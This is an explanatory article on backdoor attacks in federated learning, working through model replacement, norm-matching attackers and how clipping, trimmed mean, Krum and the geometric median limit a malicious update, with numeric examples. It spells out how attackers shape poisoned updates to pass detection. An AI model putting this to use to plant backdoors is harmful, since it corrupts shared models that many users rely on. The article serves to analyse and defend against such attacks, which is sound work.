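# Why backdoor attacks on federated learning imitate the norm and statistics of honest updates

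## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and what can the server see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, who never share the data itself. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with phones in mind. The photographs people take and the words they type would make good training data, but much of this data is private, so the phones train the model themselves and send only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. Since the server never inspects the data, it has little way of knowing whether a participant trained honestly. A dishonest participant can try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, is present in the input.

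Many defences look for malicious participants by measuring the updates they send, especially their size and their distance from other participants' updates. Attackers have responded by making their updates resemble honest ones. How much this helps them depends on how the server combines the updates.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to a random selection of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client briefly trains the model on its own data, subtracts the parameters it received from its new ones, and sends back the difference, called its *update*. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and starts the next round with a new selection of clients.

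If w is the current model and u₁, …, uₘ are the updates of the m clients in the round, plain averaging gives

new model = w + (u₁ + … + uₘ) / m.

McMahan and colleagues weight each client's update by how much data the client has. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset. Its test tasks range from 100 clients with 10 per round to about 660,000 clients with 50 per round. Averaging is the simplest *aggregation rule*, which is any function that combines many updates into one.

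### Length, direction and spread

An update may have millions of coordinates, so defenders boil it down to a few measurements. Its *L2 norm* is its ordinary length: square every coordinate, add the squares, take the square root. The update (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths. To get it, multiply the updates coordinate by coordinate, add the products, and divide by the product of the two norms. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. The distance between two updates is the norm of their difference. Here is how three other updates compare with (3, 4):

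| Update | L2 norm | Cosine with (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (40, 30) | 50 | 0.96 | 45.2 |

The second row has a typical norm but points in a completely different direction. The third row is the first multiplied by ten, so its norm is ten times as large but its cosine is the same.

Honest updates generally differ from one another because clients' data differ, which is called *heterogeneity*. One person types about football and another about chemistry, and McMahan and colleagues took it as a defining property of the setting that no single user's data represents the whole population. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports that honest updates were almost at right angles to each other, as in the second row. This is harder for defenders than if honest updates were close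 together and pointed roughly the same way, like (3, 4) and (4, 3).

Heterogeneity also means that large honest updates can have a small average. For example, if m updates of length 5 are all at right angles to each other, their average has length 5/√m, which is 0.5 for 100 clients.

### Why clean tests miss a backdoor

An attacker taking part in a training round might simply try to wreck the model, which is called an untargeted attack. Such attacks tend to be discovered because the server eventually detects that accuracy is not improving (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021, *RoFL*).

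A backdoor attacker wants a much narrower change. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds but handles other pictures correctly. In another, a keyboard model completes a certain sentence with a word the attacker picked, such as a brand name. The trigger can be a natural feature, such as the car's colour, or a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to the image. *FAROS* (2026) defines a successful attack as one where the model gives the chosen output on triggered inputs and its performance on clean inputs is indistinguishable from an honest model's.

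Each condition has its own measure. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) reports clean accuracy on untouched test data and ASR on a separate triggered set. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review of backdoors that several clients plant together, excludes from the ASR any input that already belongs to the target class. Older figures may include such inputs, which can inflate the ASR. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a simple pixel-pattern attack failed completely but still scored 10% because 10% of the images really were birds, the target class.

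Researchers can compute the ASR because they planted the trigger. A server facing a real attacker does not know the trigger, so it can at best measure clean accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs whose 50,000 training images include 30 green cars. On a test set with the same proportion, a model that mislabelled every green car would lose 0.06 percentage points of accuracy, far too little to notice against the normal variation between rounds. If the trigger were an artificial pixel pattern, it would not appear in the clean test set at all.

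### Model replacement

Averaging makes even this narrow goal hard to reach. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and one has trained a model that contains the backdoor. Its update enters the average at a hundredth of its size, while the other 99 updates move the model in other directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this simple approach in a single round, and it failed to plant the backdoor.

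Their alternative, which they first posted in 2018 and called *model replacement*, is to multiply the update beforehand by whatever number the server is going to divide by. Write w for the current model, x for the attacker's backdoored model and h for the sum of the 99 honest updates. The attacker sends 100(x − w), and the server computes

w + [100(x − w) + h] / 100 = x + h/100.

The new shared model is the attacker's model plus a remainder. Late in training the remainder is small, since by then the honest updates mostly cancel. (The divisor need not equal the number of clients in the round, because the server may apply a learning rate of its own. It came to 100 in both of the tasks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, one of which had only ten clients per round.)

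After one such update, accuracy on the backdoor task jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually over later rounds, while accuracy on the main task did not fall. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, which they describe as concurrent and independent work. In their attack, a single client boosted its update to offset the averaging, which made the shared model misclassify a chosen image with high confidence.

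Scaling makes the attacker's update easy to detect by its norm. If honest updates have norm 5 and the attacker's update also had norm 5 before scaling, it now has norm 500. Comparing cosines between clients doesn't reveal the attack, because scaling leaves the update's direction unchanged, and the update is at right angles to the others, just as honest updates are to one another.

This is why defenders focused on the norm so early. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, reasoned that "boosted attacks are likely to produce updates with large norms". They tested a norm limit on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 mitigated the attack with almost no effect on the main task. With 30 equally weighted clients, an update of norm 3 can shift the average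 by at most 0.1, however the attacker built it. Lycklama and colleagues found that a norm limit stopped single-round model replacement on common kinds of input, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

A norm limit counters scaling, but an attacker does not always need to scale. *Beyond Corner Patches* deliberately leaves malicious updates unscaled so that their magnitudes are similar to those of honest updates. Without scaling, the attack is slower or requires more clients. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20% of the participants to achieve with poisoned data alone what scaled updates achieved with 1%. Model replacement is still a concern, and a backdoor combined with it is the primary threat that the defence *CARVY-FL* (2026) addresses.

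### What the attacker controls and knows

An attacker can compromise real clients or register fake ones. Researchers usually assume that the attacker fully controls those clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker can choose the training data and procedure, alter the result before sending it, and change tactics from round to round. The attacker doesn't control the aggregation rule or what honest clients do.

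Papers differ more on how many clients the attacker controls. Bhagoji and colleagues allow exactly one. Lycklama and colleagues assume under 5% of the clients in a round, because a typical system has hundreds of thousands of clients and they consider compromising a large share of them unrealistic. Dao and colleagues assume 10% of all clients, and *FAROS* requires only that most of the clients selected in each round are honest. The number of attackers affects how often the attack succeeds. Across 30 combinations of dataset, model and attack conditions, Lian and colleagues compared a single attacker with a larger group using the same trigger. The larger group had a higher ASR in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average.

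The server samples clients at random, so a fixed share of malicious clients in the population also does not mean a fixed share in each round. In the CIFAR-10 setting of Dao and colleagues, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 clients per round. About a third of rounds will contain no malicious client, and about a quarter will contain two or more. Fewer than one round in a thousand will contain five or more, which breaks the honest-majority assumption. Experiments that include the attacker in every round therefore test a stronger attacker than the stated percentage of malicious clients suggests.

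An attacker who could read the honest updates would know exactly what range to imitate, but one without that access has to estimate it from the data and clients under their own control. Dao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the other clients nor the aggregation rule. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) assumes a better-informed attacker, who may adapt to the visible structure of the defence but does not see the current honest updates or the server's thresholds. Sun and colleagues let the attacker know the norm limit. These assumptions affect how much a defence's reported success shows, because a defence that works only while its threshold is secret is a weaker result than one that still works after the threshold is disclosed.

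### What the server can check

Bhagoji and colleagues list two checks a server could run on a single update. It could add the update to the model and test whether accuracy on held-out data falls, or measure whether the update differs statistically from the rest. In their experiments, both checks exposed the plain boosted attack in every round.

The accuracy check is difficult to use. It requires clean test data, which Dao and colleagues assume the server lacks, since collecting it would undercut the privacy that motivates federated learning. The check would also reject honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 without any attack, starting from a shared model that was already 91% accurate. Of the 100 honest participants, 28 submitted a model at least once with an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected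 every such update would lose much of the unusual data it set out to learn from. The server can still check the statistics of the updates, but heterogeneity limits this check too, because any threshold must be loose enough to admit honest clients with unusual data.

In some systems the server cannot see individual updates, because an update can leak private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if the user typed a certain word, so the non-zero entries of the update reveal which words the user recently typed. Their remedy, *secure aggregation*, lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If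 two clients hold the values 4 and 7 and agree on the mask 20, they send 24 and −13. Neither number alone reveals the client's value, but their sum is still 11. The full protocol also works when some phones drop out partway through.

A defender cannot tell from the sum which client contributed what. The mask that hides an honest client's vocabulary can also hide a malicious client's hugely scaled update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that anomaly detection was impossible under the existing protocol, and said that combining it with secure aggregation, both securely and efficiently, was a difficult open problem.

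Later work has solved part of that problem. Lycklama and colleagues built a system in which each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the norm of its encrypted update is under the limit. Such a proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (2025) combines a newer form of secure aggregation with existing methods of this kind. The proofs require extra computation from the clients, a trade-off that *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes as inherent.

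A client can prove that its update is within a norm limit without reference to other clients' updates, because the limit applies to each update separately. According to Lycklama and colleagues, rules that compare updates with each other would require general-purpose secure computation, which uses too many resources to be practical. Most research on such rules, including that of Dao and colleagues, therefore assumes a trustworthy server that reads every update unencrypted.

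## How does each aggregation rule decide what an update counts for?

A server can *reject* an unusual update by leaving it out of the result, *shorten* it while keeping its direction, or *reweight* it by giving it a smaller share of an average without changing its coordinates. Aggregation rules differ in which of these they do and in which measurement they base it on.

We can use one example for all the rules. Five clients each send an update with two coordinates. Four are honest and send (3, 1), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean is (1.75, 1). The fifth is malicious and sends (13, 1).

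### The plain mean

The plain mean gives each of the m updates a weight of 1/m, whatever the update contains. In the example, the mean is (4, 1), so a single client has pushed the first coordinate above every honest client's value.

Choosing different fixed weights doesn't solve the problem. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if a rule multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds the results, one client who knows the other updates can make the total equal any vector it chooses. (A *Byzantine* participant is one that may send anything.) To limit a malicious client, a rule's treatment of each update has to depend on the updates themselves.

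### Rules based on the norm

Norm rejection drops every update whose norm exceeds a limit M and averages the rest. Norm clipping keeps every update but replaces each update u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M),

where ‖u‖ is the norm of u. An update within the limit is divided by 1 and stays as it was. A longer one ends up with norm exactly M.

The honest updates in the example have norms between 1 and 3.2, and the malicious one has norm 13.04. With a norm threshold of M = 4, rejection removes the malicious update and returns the honest mean, (1.75, 1). Clipping shrinks the malicious update to (3.99, 0.31), and the average of all five updates is (2.20, 0.86).

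Rejection does better here only because the malicious client ignored the limit. Sun and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who knows M will always stay within it, and then the two rules treat the malicious update identically. The rules still differ when an honest client's unusual data produce an update longer than M, which rejection discards and clipping shortens without changing its direction.

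The limit can change from round to round. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) sets it to the median norm of each round's updates, so about half of them are shortened. A variant called centred clipping measures length from a reference point, usually the previous round's result, instead of from zero.

None of these versions takes direction into account. Benjamin and colleagues object to clipping for this reason, giving the example of malicious updates that have similar norms to honest ones but point in different directions. Clipping also works like the plain mean for updates below the limit, so an update of norm 3.9 has more effect than one of norm 2 in the same direction.

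### Rules that work one coordinate at a time

The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* treats each coordinate as a separate list of m numbers. It sorts the list, drops a fixed share β from each end, and averages what remains:

result in coordinate j = (sum of the remaining values in coordinate j) / ((1 − 2β)m).

Benjamin and colleagues use β = 0.2, which for five clients means dropping the highest and lowest value in each coordinate. The first coordinates in the example are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 13, so the rule drops 0 and 13 and averages the rest to get 2.33. The second coordinates are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so it drops 0 and 2 and gets 1, making the result (2.33, 1).

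The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value in each list, which gives (2, 1) here. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules for distributed training, under weaker assumptions for the median.

Trimming rejects individual values rather than whole clients. It dropped the malicious client's 13, but that client's second coordinate was a 1, which trimming treats the same as the honest 1s. In a model with millions of parameters, the rule can drop a client's value in some coordinates and keep it in others. It also drops honest values at the extremes, such as the 0 in the first coordinate. The result can be a vector that no client sent, such as (2, 1).

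### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates with one another. The server first assumes some number f of malicious clients. It then gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours (most papers write n for the number of clients, hence "n − f − 2"):

score of uᵢ = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the m − f − 2 updates uⱼ closest to uᵢ.

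Krum returns the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

With five clients and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update (3, 1) is at a squared distance of 2 from both (2, 2) and (2, 0), so it scores 4. The other honest updates score 6, 6 and 10, and the malicious one scores 222. Krum returns the lowest-scoring update, (3, 1), which is honest but not the closest to the honest mean.

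Krum leaves the most distant updates out of each score to prevent an attack by two colluding clients. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this attack defeats a simpler rule, which selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One client sends an extremely distant update, which drags the average of all the updates away from the honest group. The other sends an update at that average, where the sum of squared distances is smallest, so the rule selects it.

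*Multi-Krum* averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of returning just one. If it keeps four in the example, it returns the honest mean, (1.75, 1). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum, and that several published comparisons found it both more robust and faster to train. They also give what they believe is the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum.

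Both versions depend on f, which the server doesn't know. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore defines Krum with an estimate of f. The number of neighbours also varies slightly between papers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), for instance, discards the f farthest updates when computing a score, while the original discards f + 1.

### The geometric median

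The *geometric median* is the point z with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates:

minimise ‖z − u₁‖ + … + ‖z − uₘ‖.

The plain mean minimises the sum of the *squared* distances to the updates. Squaring makes a distant update count for far more, so a rule that minimises the sum of the unsquared distances behaves very differently.

No simple formula gives the geometric median, so a server has to approach it in steps. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, did this with a version of a classical method called Weiszfeld's algorithm. They named the resulting training procedure RFA. With equally weighted clients, each pass works like this:

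1. Take the current estimate z and measure its distance to each update.
2. Give each update the weight βᵢ = 1 / ‖uᵢ − z‖.
3. Replace z with the weighted mean (β₁u₁ + … + βₘuₘ) / (β₁ + … + βₘ).

Dividing by a distance is numerically unstable when z almost coincides with an update. Pillutla and colleagues therefore replace any distance below a small number ν, which they set to one millionth, with ν itself. This is the "smoothed" part of their smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm. They also multiply each weight by the client's share of the data, and they combine whole models instead of updates. Combining models gives an equivalent result because every client started from the same parameters, and adding those to every update shifts the median by the same amount.

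Suppose the server starts from the plain mean of the example, (4, 1). The malicious update is at distance 9, so its weight is 0.11. The honest update (3, 1) is at distance 1, so its weight is 1. The new weighted mean is (2.76, 1), so a single pass removes most of the malicious client's effect on the mean. Further passes bring the estimate closer to the exact median, (2.58, 1). Pillutla and colleagues found in their experiments that three to five passes gave a good approximation, and they trained with three.

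### Why every distant update pulls equally hard

It is tempting to conclude that a distant update has little influence, because its weight is small. But the weight multiplies a long displacement. The contribution of uᵢ to the movement of the estimate is

βᵢ(uᵢ − z) = (uᵢ − z) / ‖uᵢ − z‖,

which is the displacement divided by its own length. It therefore always has length one. An update twice as far away has half the weight and twice the displacement, and the two cancel exactly.

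Step 3 can be rewritten in terms of these pulls:

new z = z + (sum of the pulls) / (sum of the weights).

Pillutla and colleagues show that each pass is a gradient step on the (smoothed) sum of distances, which is another way of stating the same thing. The estimate stops moving when the pulls cancel. At (2.58, 1), they do:

| Update | Distance from the median | Weight | Pull (weight × displacement) |
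|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.42 | 2.37 | (1, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 1.15 | 0.87 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| (2, 0) | 1.15 | 0.87 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| (0, 1) | 2.58 | 0.39 | (−1, 0) |
| (13, 1), malicious | 10.42 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |

The malicious update and the honest update (3, 1) pull equally hard in the same direction, although the malicious one is about 25 times as far away. If the malicious client had sent (1003, 1), its weight would have been about 0.001, but its pull would still have been (1, 0) and the median would not have moved. The pull and the median would also have been the same if it had sent (3.1, 1), which looks like an ordinary honest update. Only an update within ν of the estimate pulls less, and this hardly matters when ν is one millionth.

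This is why the geometric median behaves so differently from a norm limit. Under clipping, the attacker gains by making an update longer until it reaches the limit, and gains nothing after that. Under the geometric median, once the update's direction from the centre is settled, its distance from the centre makes no difference to its pull. (How far one unit of pull moves the median is another matter, which depends on how widely the other updates are spread.)

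Benjamin and colleagues also test a rule based on the Huber loss, which weights each update by min(1, τ/distance), where distance is measured from the estimate and τ is a threshold. Updates within τ of the estimate pull on it in proportion to their distance, as in the plain mean, while all updates beyond τ pull with the same strength, as in the geometric median.

### What each rule removes

Some papers describe the geometric median as if it filtered clients out. Benjamin and colleagues group RFA with Krum as methods that "select a central update" and discard most clients' gradients. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, groups the geometric median with Multi-Krum as rules that exclude updates outside a boundary.

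This is correct for Krum but not for the geometric median. RFA never flags a client, has no cut-off distance, and gives every update a weight above zero, as the formula in the appendix of *FedSECA* also shows. It also doesn't select an update, since the median is usually a point that no client sent. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction, noting that Krum returns a *medoid*, which is one of the inputs and can differ from the geometric median even when every client is honest.

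Giving an update a tiny weight can produce a noticeably different result from removing it. In the example, the malicious update has about 2% of the total weight at the median, compared with 20% in the plain mean, but removing it would still move the median from (2.58, 1) to (2, 1).

The table below compares the aggregation rules. The results in the last column come from one arrangement of five points, and a different arrangement could easily reverse their order.

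| Rule | What it measures | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Nothing | Keeps every update at equal weight | (4, 1) |
| Norm rejection | Total norm | Rejects updates | (1.75, 1) |
| Norm clipping | Total norm | Shortens updates | (2.20, 0.86) |
| Trimmed mean | Rank within each coordinate | Rejects single values | (2.33, 1) |
| Coordinate-wise median | Rank within each coordinate | Rejects all but the middle value | (2, 1) |
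| Krum | Distances between pairs of updates | Rejects all updates but one | (3, 1) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | Distances between pairs of updates | Rejects the highest-scoring updates | (1.75, 1) |
| Geometric median | Distance and direction from a central estimate | Reweights updates | (2.58, 1) |

To look honest, an attacker therefore has to do something different under each rule. Under a norm limit, the update only has to be short enough overall. Trimming requires an ordinary value in each coordinate, and Krum requires the update to be close to others. The geometric median excludes no update, but each one pulls on the result with equal strength, so an attacker can influence it only by choosing the direction of that pull.

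The rules also differ in what the server must decide in advance. Clipping needs a limit on the norm, trimming needs the share of values to drop, and Krum needs f, an estimate of how many clients are malicious. RFA needs no such estimate, but it stops being reliable if malicious clients hold half of the total weight.

### Which rules work when the server sees only a sum?

Krum in its ordinary form cannot run under secure aggregation, because it needs the distance between every pair of updates and the server gets only their sum. For example, the server gets 11 whether two clients hold 4 and 7 or 5 and 6, although the second pair is much closer together. The trimmed mean has a similar problem because it requires sorting individual values, which the server cannot see. Pillutla and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to run such rules securely. General-purpose secure computation can do it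 in principle, but with the high overhead that Lycklama and colleagues described.

RFA avoids the problem because each of its passes is a weighted mean, which needs only two sums. The server sends out the current estimate z. Each client measures the distance from z to its own update, computes its own weight, and submits the weight and the weight times the update, both masked. In the first pass of the example, the server would obtain a total of 2.26 for the weights and (6.23, 2.26) for the weighted updates. Dividing the second total by the first gives the weighted mean, (2.76, 1). The server never receives an individual update or distance. Since each pass needs its own secure sum, three passes require about three times as much communication as plain averaging.

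RFA also scales better with the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of client updates, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples its computation. When Benjamin and colleagues timed both rules on unencrypted updates, Krum was slightly faster with 4 clients, but with 256 clients it took about 33 times as long as RFA.

The secure version has a serious weakness, however, because it relies on clients to compute their own weights. Pillutla and colleagues let a malicious client send any update it likes, but assume that it then keeps this update fixed and reports the correct weight in every pass. Without that assumption, the server is again adding up numbers that a malicious client can choose freely, and Blanchard and colleagues showed that a single client can then control the result. Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built from repeated secure averages can withstand clients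 that also misbehave during aggregation. They suggest that secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, might enforce the correct calculation. A server that reads the updates unencrypted can compute the weights itself, but its clients lose the privacy that secure aggregation was meant to provide.

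## How far does a malicious update move the result as it grows?

A longer malicious update puts more of the backdoor into an average, but it also stands out more. In a simple symmetric case, we can calculate exactly how far the result moves under each rule as the update gets longer.

### Ten clients

Ten clients take part in a round, eight honest and two malicious. The honest updates have a mean of zero, and each is at distance R from that mean and equally far from all the others. The two malicious clients send identical updates at distance D from the honest mean, in a direction perpendicular to every honest update. The *displacement* is how far the aggregated result moves in that direction.

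The honest mean is zero, so every honest update has norm R and every malicious update has norm D. An attacker who matches the honest norm therefore sets D = R.

The set-up is idealised but plausible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates are almost at right angles to each other, and late in training such updates mostly cancel. The number of clients is also similar to that in *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), where the server samples 10 of 100 clients per round and three of those 10 are malicious.

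Krum compares distances between updates, so we need those as well. Eight updates that add up to zero can't all be exactly at right angles, since they have to cancel. Each pair points very slightly apart, with a cosine of −1/7, which gives a squared distance of

R² + R² + 2R²/7 = 16R²/7,

or a distance of about 1.51R. The squared distance between a malicious and an honest update is R² + D². If D = R, that is a distance of about 1.41R, so a malicious update with the honest norm is slightly closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another.

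### The mean, clipping and rejection

Under the plain mean, the honest updates cancel out and the malicious ones have 20% of the weight, so the result moves by 0.2D. This displacement grows in proportion to the length of the malicious updates, without limit.

Suppose the server clips updates to a maximum norm of R. Benjamin and colleagues set the limit at the median norm, which is also R here because eight of the ten updates have norm R. With this limit, the displacement is 0.2D when D is at most R, and 0.2R for any larger D. The maximum displacement is proportional to the limit, so a limit of 2R allows up to 0.4R.

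Under norm rejection, a malicious update also moves the result by 0.2D up to the limit, but the server discards any update beyond it. If the limit is R and an attacker sends an update of norm 1.01R, rejection removes its entire effect, whereas clipping scales it down to norm R and lets it move the result as far as any update at the limit would.

### Krum's cut-off

With ten clients and f = 2, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. Subramanian and colleagues use the mean instead, which produces the same ranking.

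A malicious update's nearest neighbour is its twin, at distance zero. The other five are honest, so its score is

5(R² + D²).

If D is above 1.13R, an honest update's six nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is

6 × 16R²/7 ≈ 13.71R².

A malicious update scores lower than an honest one as long as 5(R² + D²) < 13.71R², or D < 1.32R. When D is below 1.13R, the malicious updates are among each honest update's nearest neighbours and lower its score, but the malicious score is still lower. At D = R, for instance, a malicious update scores 10R² and an honest one 13.14R².

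Krum therefore returns a malicious update whenever D is below about 1.32R. Because Krum returns only one update, the displacement is then all of D, five times the displacement under the plain mean. Above the cut-off, Krum returns an honest update and the displacement is zero. That update is still at distance R from the honest mean, so Krum discards most of what the honest clients have in common even when it works as intended.

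Malicious clients that send identical updates help each other, because each has a neighbour at distance zero. One attacker among nine clients, with f = 1, would face a cut-off of 1.13R. If three of ten clients sent identical malicious updates and the server set f = 3, the cut-off would rise to 1.70R.

Multi-Krum has the same cut-off as Krum, but it averages the malicious updates with honest ones. If it keeps eight of the ten updates, it includes both malicious ones up to the cut-off of 1.32R, and they move the result by 2D/8, or D/4. Above the cut-off, it keeps only the eight honest updates and returns their mean.

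### Where the geometric median settles

Each update pulls on the geometric median with a strength of one, unless the two coincide. We can find the median by working out where the pulls cancel.

By symmetry, the median must lie on the straight line from the honest mean to the malicious updates. Suppose it has moved a distance z along this line. The two malicious updates pull it further along with a combined strength of 2. The eight honest updates pull it back, but mostly sideways, because they lie far off to the sides of the line. Their sideways pulls cancel. The part of each honest pull that acts along the line is

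z / √(R² + z²),

which is the distance back along the line divided by the total distance. The pulls balance when

8z / √(R² + z²) = 2.

Squaring both sides and solving for z gives z = R/√15, or about 0.258R. D does not appear in the equation, so the displacement is the same whether the malicious updates are at distance R or 1,000R.

With m clients, f of them malicious, the same steps give

z = fR / √((m − f)² − f²).

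With one, two, three and four malicious clients out of ten, the displacement is 0.11R, 0.26R, 0.47R and 0.89R. It rises faster than the number of attackers because each added attacker also leaves one fewer honest client to resist the pull. With five attackers the denominator is zero, and distant attackers can move the median any distance. This agrees with the limit that Pillutla and colleagues give for RFA, which is half the total weight.

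Heterogeneity among the honest updates also helps the attacker. In the formula, doubling their spread doubles R and therefore the displacement.

### How a small attack captures the median

The balance at 0.258R holds only if the malicious updates lie beyond that point. If they are closer, the median stops exactly at their position, because they would pull it back if it moved any further.

When D = 0.1R, the honest updates pull the median back with a combined strength of 8 × 0.1/√1.01, or about 0.80. The median stays in place because the malicious updates can hold it against a pull of up to 2. Two of the ten clients therefore determine the result completely, even though the updates from the other eight have a mean of zero.

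The displacement here is only 0.1R, but the plain mean would have moved just 0.02R. Capture depends on several updates coinciding, because their combined strength is then concentrated at one point, while the honest updates are scattered around the centre and barely resist small movements. Two honest clients who happened to send the same update near the centre would capture the median in the same way.

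The geometric median moves further than the plain mean for any D below 1.29R, because the median moves 0.258R and the mean moves 0.2D. When the norms match, for example, the median moves 0.258R and the mean 0.2R. The median is considered robust because of how it behaves at larger distances.

### What the attacker gains by matching the norm

The table shows how far the result moves in the malicious direction at three distances, and the farthest an attacker could move it by choosing D freely. It omits the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, whose response depends on how the malicious deviation is divided among coordinates.

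| Rule | D = 0.1R | D = R | D = 10R | Largest for any D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.02R | 0.2R | 2R | No limit |
| Norm clipping at R | 0.02R | 0.2R | 0.2R | 0.2R |
| Norm rejection above R | 0.02R | 0.2R | 0 | 0.2R |
| Krum | 0.1R | R | 0 | 1.32R |
| Multi-Krum, keeping eight | 0.025R | 0.25R | 0 | 0.33R |
| Exact geometric median | 0.1R | 0.258R | 0.258R | 0.258R |

Under rejection, Krum and Multi-Krum, norm matching determines whether malicious updates move the result at all. Updates of norm 10R don't move it under any of the three rules, while updates of norm R move it by at least 0.2R.

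Under clipping, exceeding the limit neither helps nor harms the attacker. With the exact geometric median, the norm makes no difference over a wider range, starting at 0.258R. Below 0.258R, shrinking an update reduces its effect.

At D = R, a malicious update moves the result further under the geometric median than under clipping, rejection or the plain mean. A distant attacker can move the result less under the median than under clipping if the server sets the clipping limit too high, above 1.29R. But a server that already clips at R would allow a larger displacement if it switched to the median.

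Dao and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule, and the example also suggests why such an attacker would still imitate honest norms. An update of norm R achieves the largest possible displacement under clipping, rejection and the geometric median, and about three quarters of the largest possible under Krum and Multi-Krum. The attacker gives up much displacement only under the plain mean. Under the geometric median, the attacker doesn't need to match the honest norm, but doing so loses no displacement and gets the update past any separate norm check the server might add.

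This comparison treats all updates at distance R as equally useful to the attacker, but an attacker may have to weaken the backdoor to bring its update down to that norm. Displacement also differs from attack success rate (ASR), since a short movement in a direction that strongly affects the model's output on triggered inputs could raise ASR more than a long movement in a direction that hardly affects it.

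### Stopping the geometric median early

Because a server runs only a few passes of Weiszfeld's algorithm, the estimate it ends up with can still depend on D.

Suppose the server starts from the plain mean, and D is so large that R is negligible by comparison. If the current estimate is at z, the honest updates are at a distance of about z and the malicious ones at D − z. Since each weight is one divided by the distance, the honest updates have a total weight of 8/z and the malicious ones 2/(D − z). The new estimate is the weighted mean, which satisfies

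new z / (D − new z) = ¼ × z / (D − z).

Each pass therefore divides the ratio z/(D − z) by four. At the plain mean, z is 0.2D and the ratio is 1/4. After one, two and three passes, the ratio is 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256, so z is D/17, D/65 and D/257. A very distant update therefore still moves the estimate by about 0.004D after three passes.

When R is not negligible, the estimate approaches 0.258R instead of zero. These are the displacements for several values of D:

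| Distance of the malicious updates | Plain mean | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Exact median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.20R | 0.24R | 0.25R | 0.26R | 0.26R |
| 10R | 2R | 0.65R | 0.31R | 0.26R | 0.26R |
| 100R | 20R | 5.9R | 1.6R | 0.47R | 0.26R |
| 1,000R | 200R | 59R | 15R | 3.9R | 0.26R |

Up to 10R, three passes are practically as good as the exact median. At 100R the displacement is almost twice that of the exact median, and at 1,000R it is fifteen times as large. The truncated geometric median is therefore still somewhat sensitive to the norm, but only to norms that a simple limit would easily catch. If the server clipped every update to R before the three passes, the displacement would never exceed 0.26R. Under secure aggregation, the server would need norm proofs like those of Lycklama and colleagues to enforce this limit.

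The 0.004D figure depends heavily on the share of malicious clients. The factor of one quarter is f/(m − f), the number of malicious clients divided by the number of honest ones. With four attackers out of ten, the factor is two thirds, and three passes starting from the mean leave about 0.16D. The approximation therefore gets worse as the share of attackers grows and the server needs more protection.

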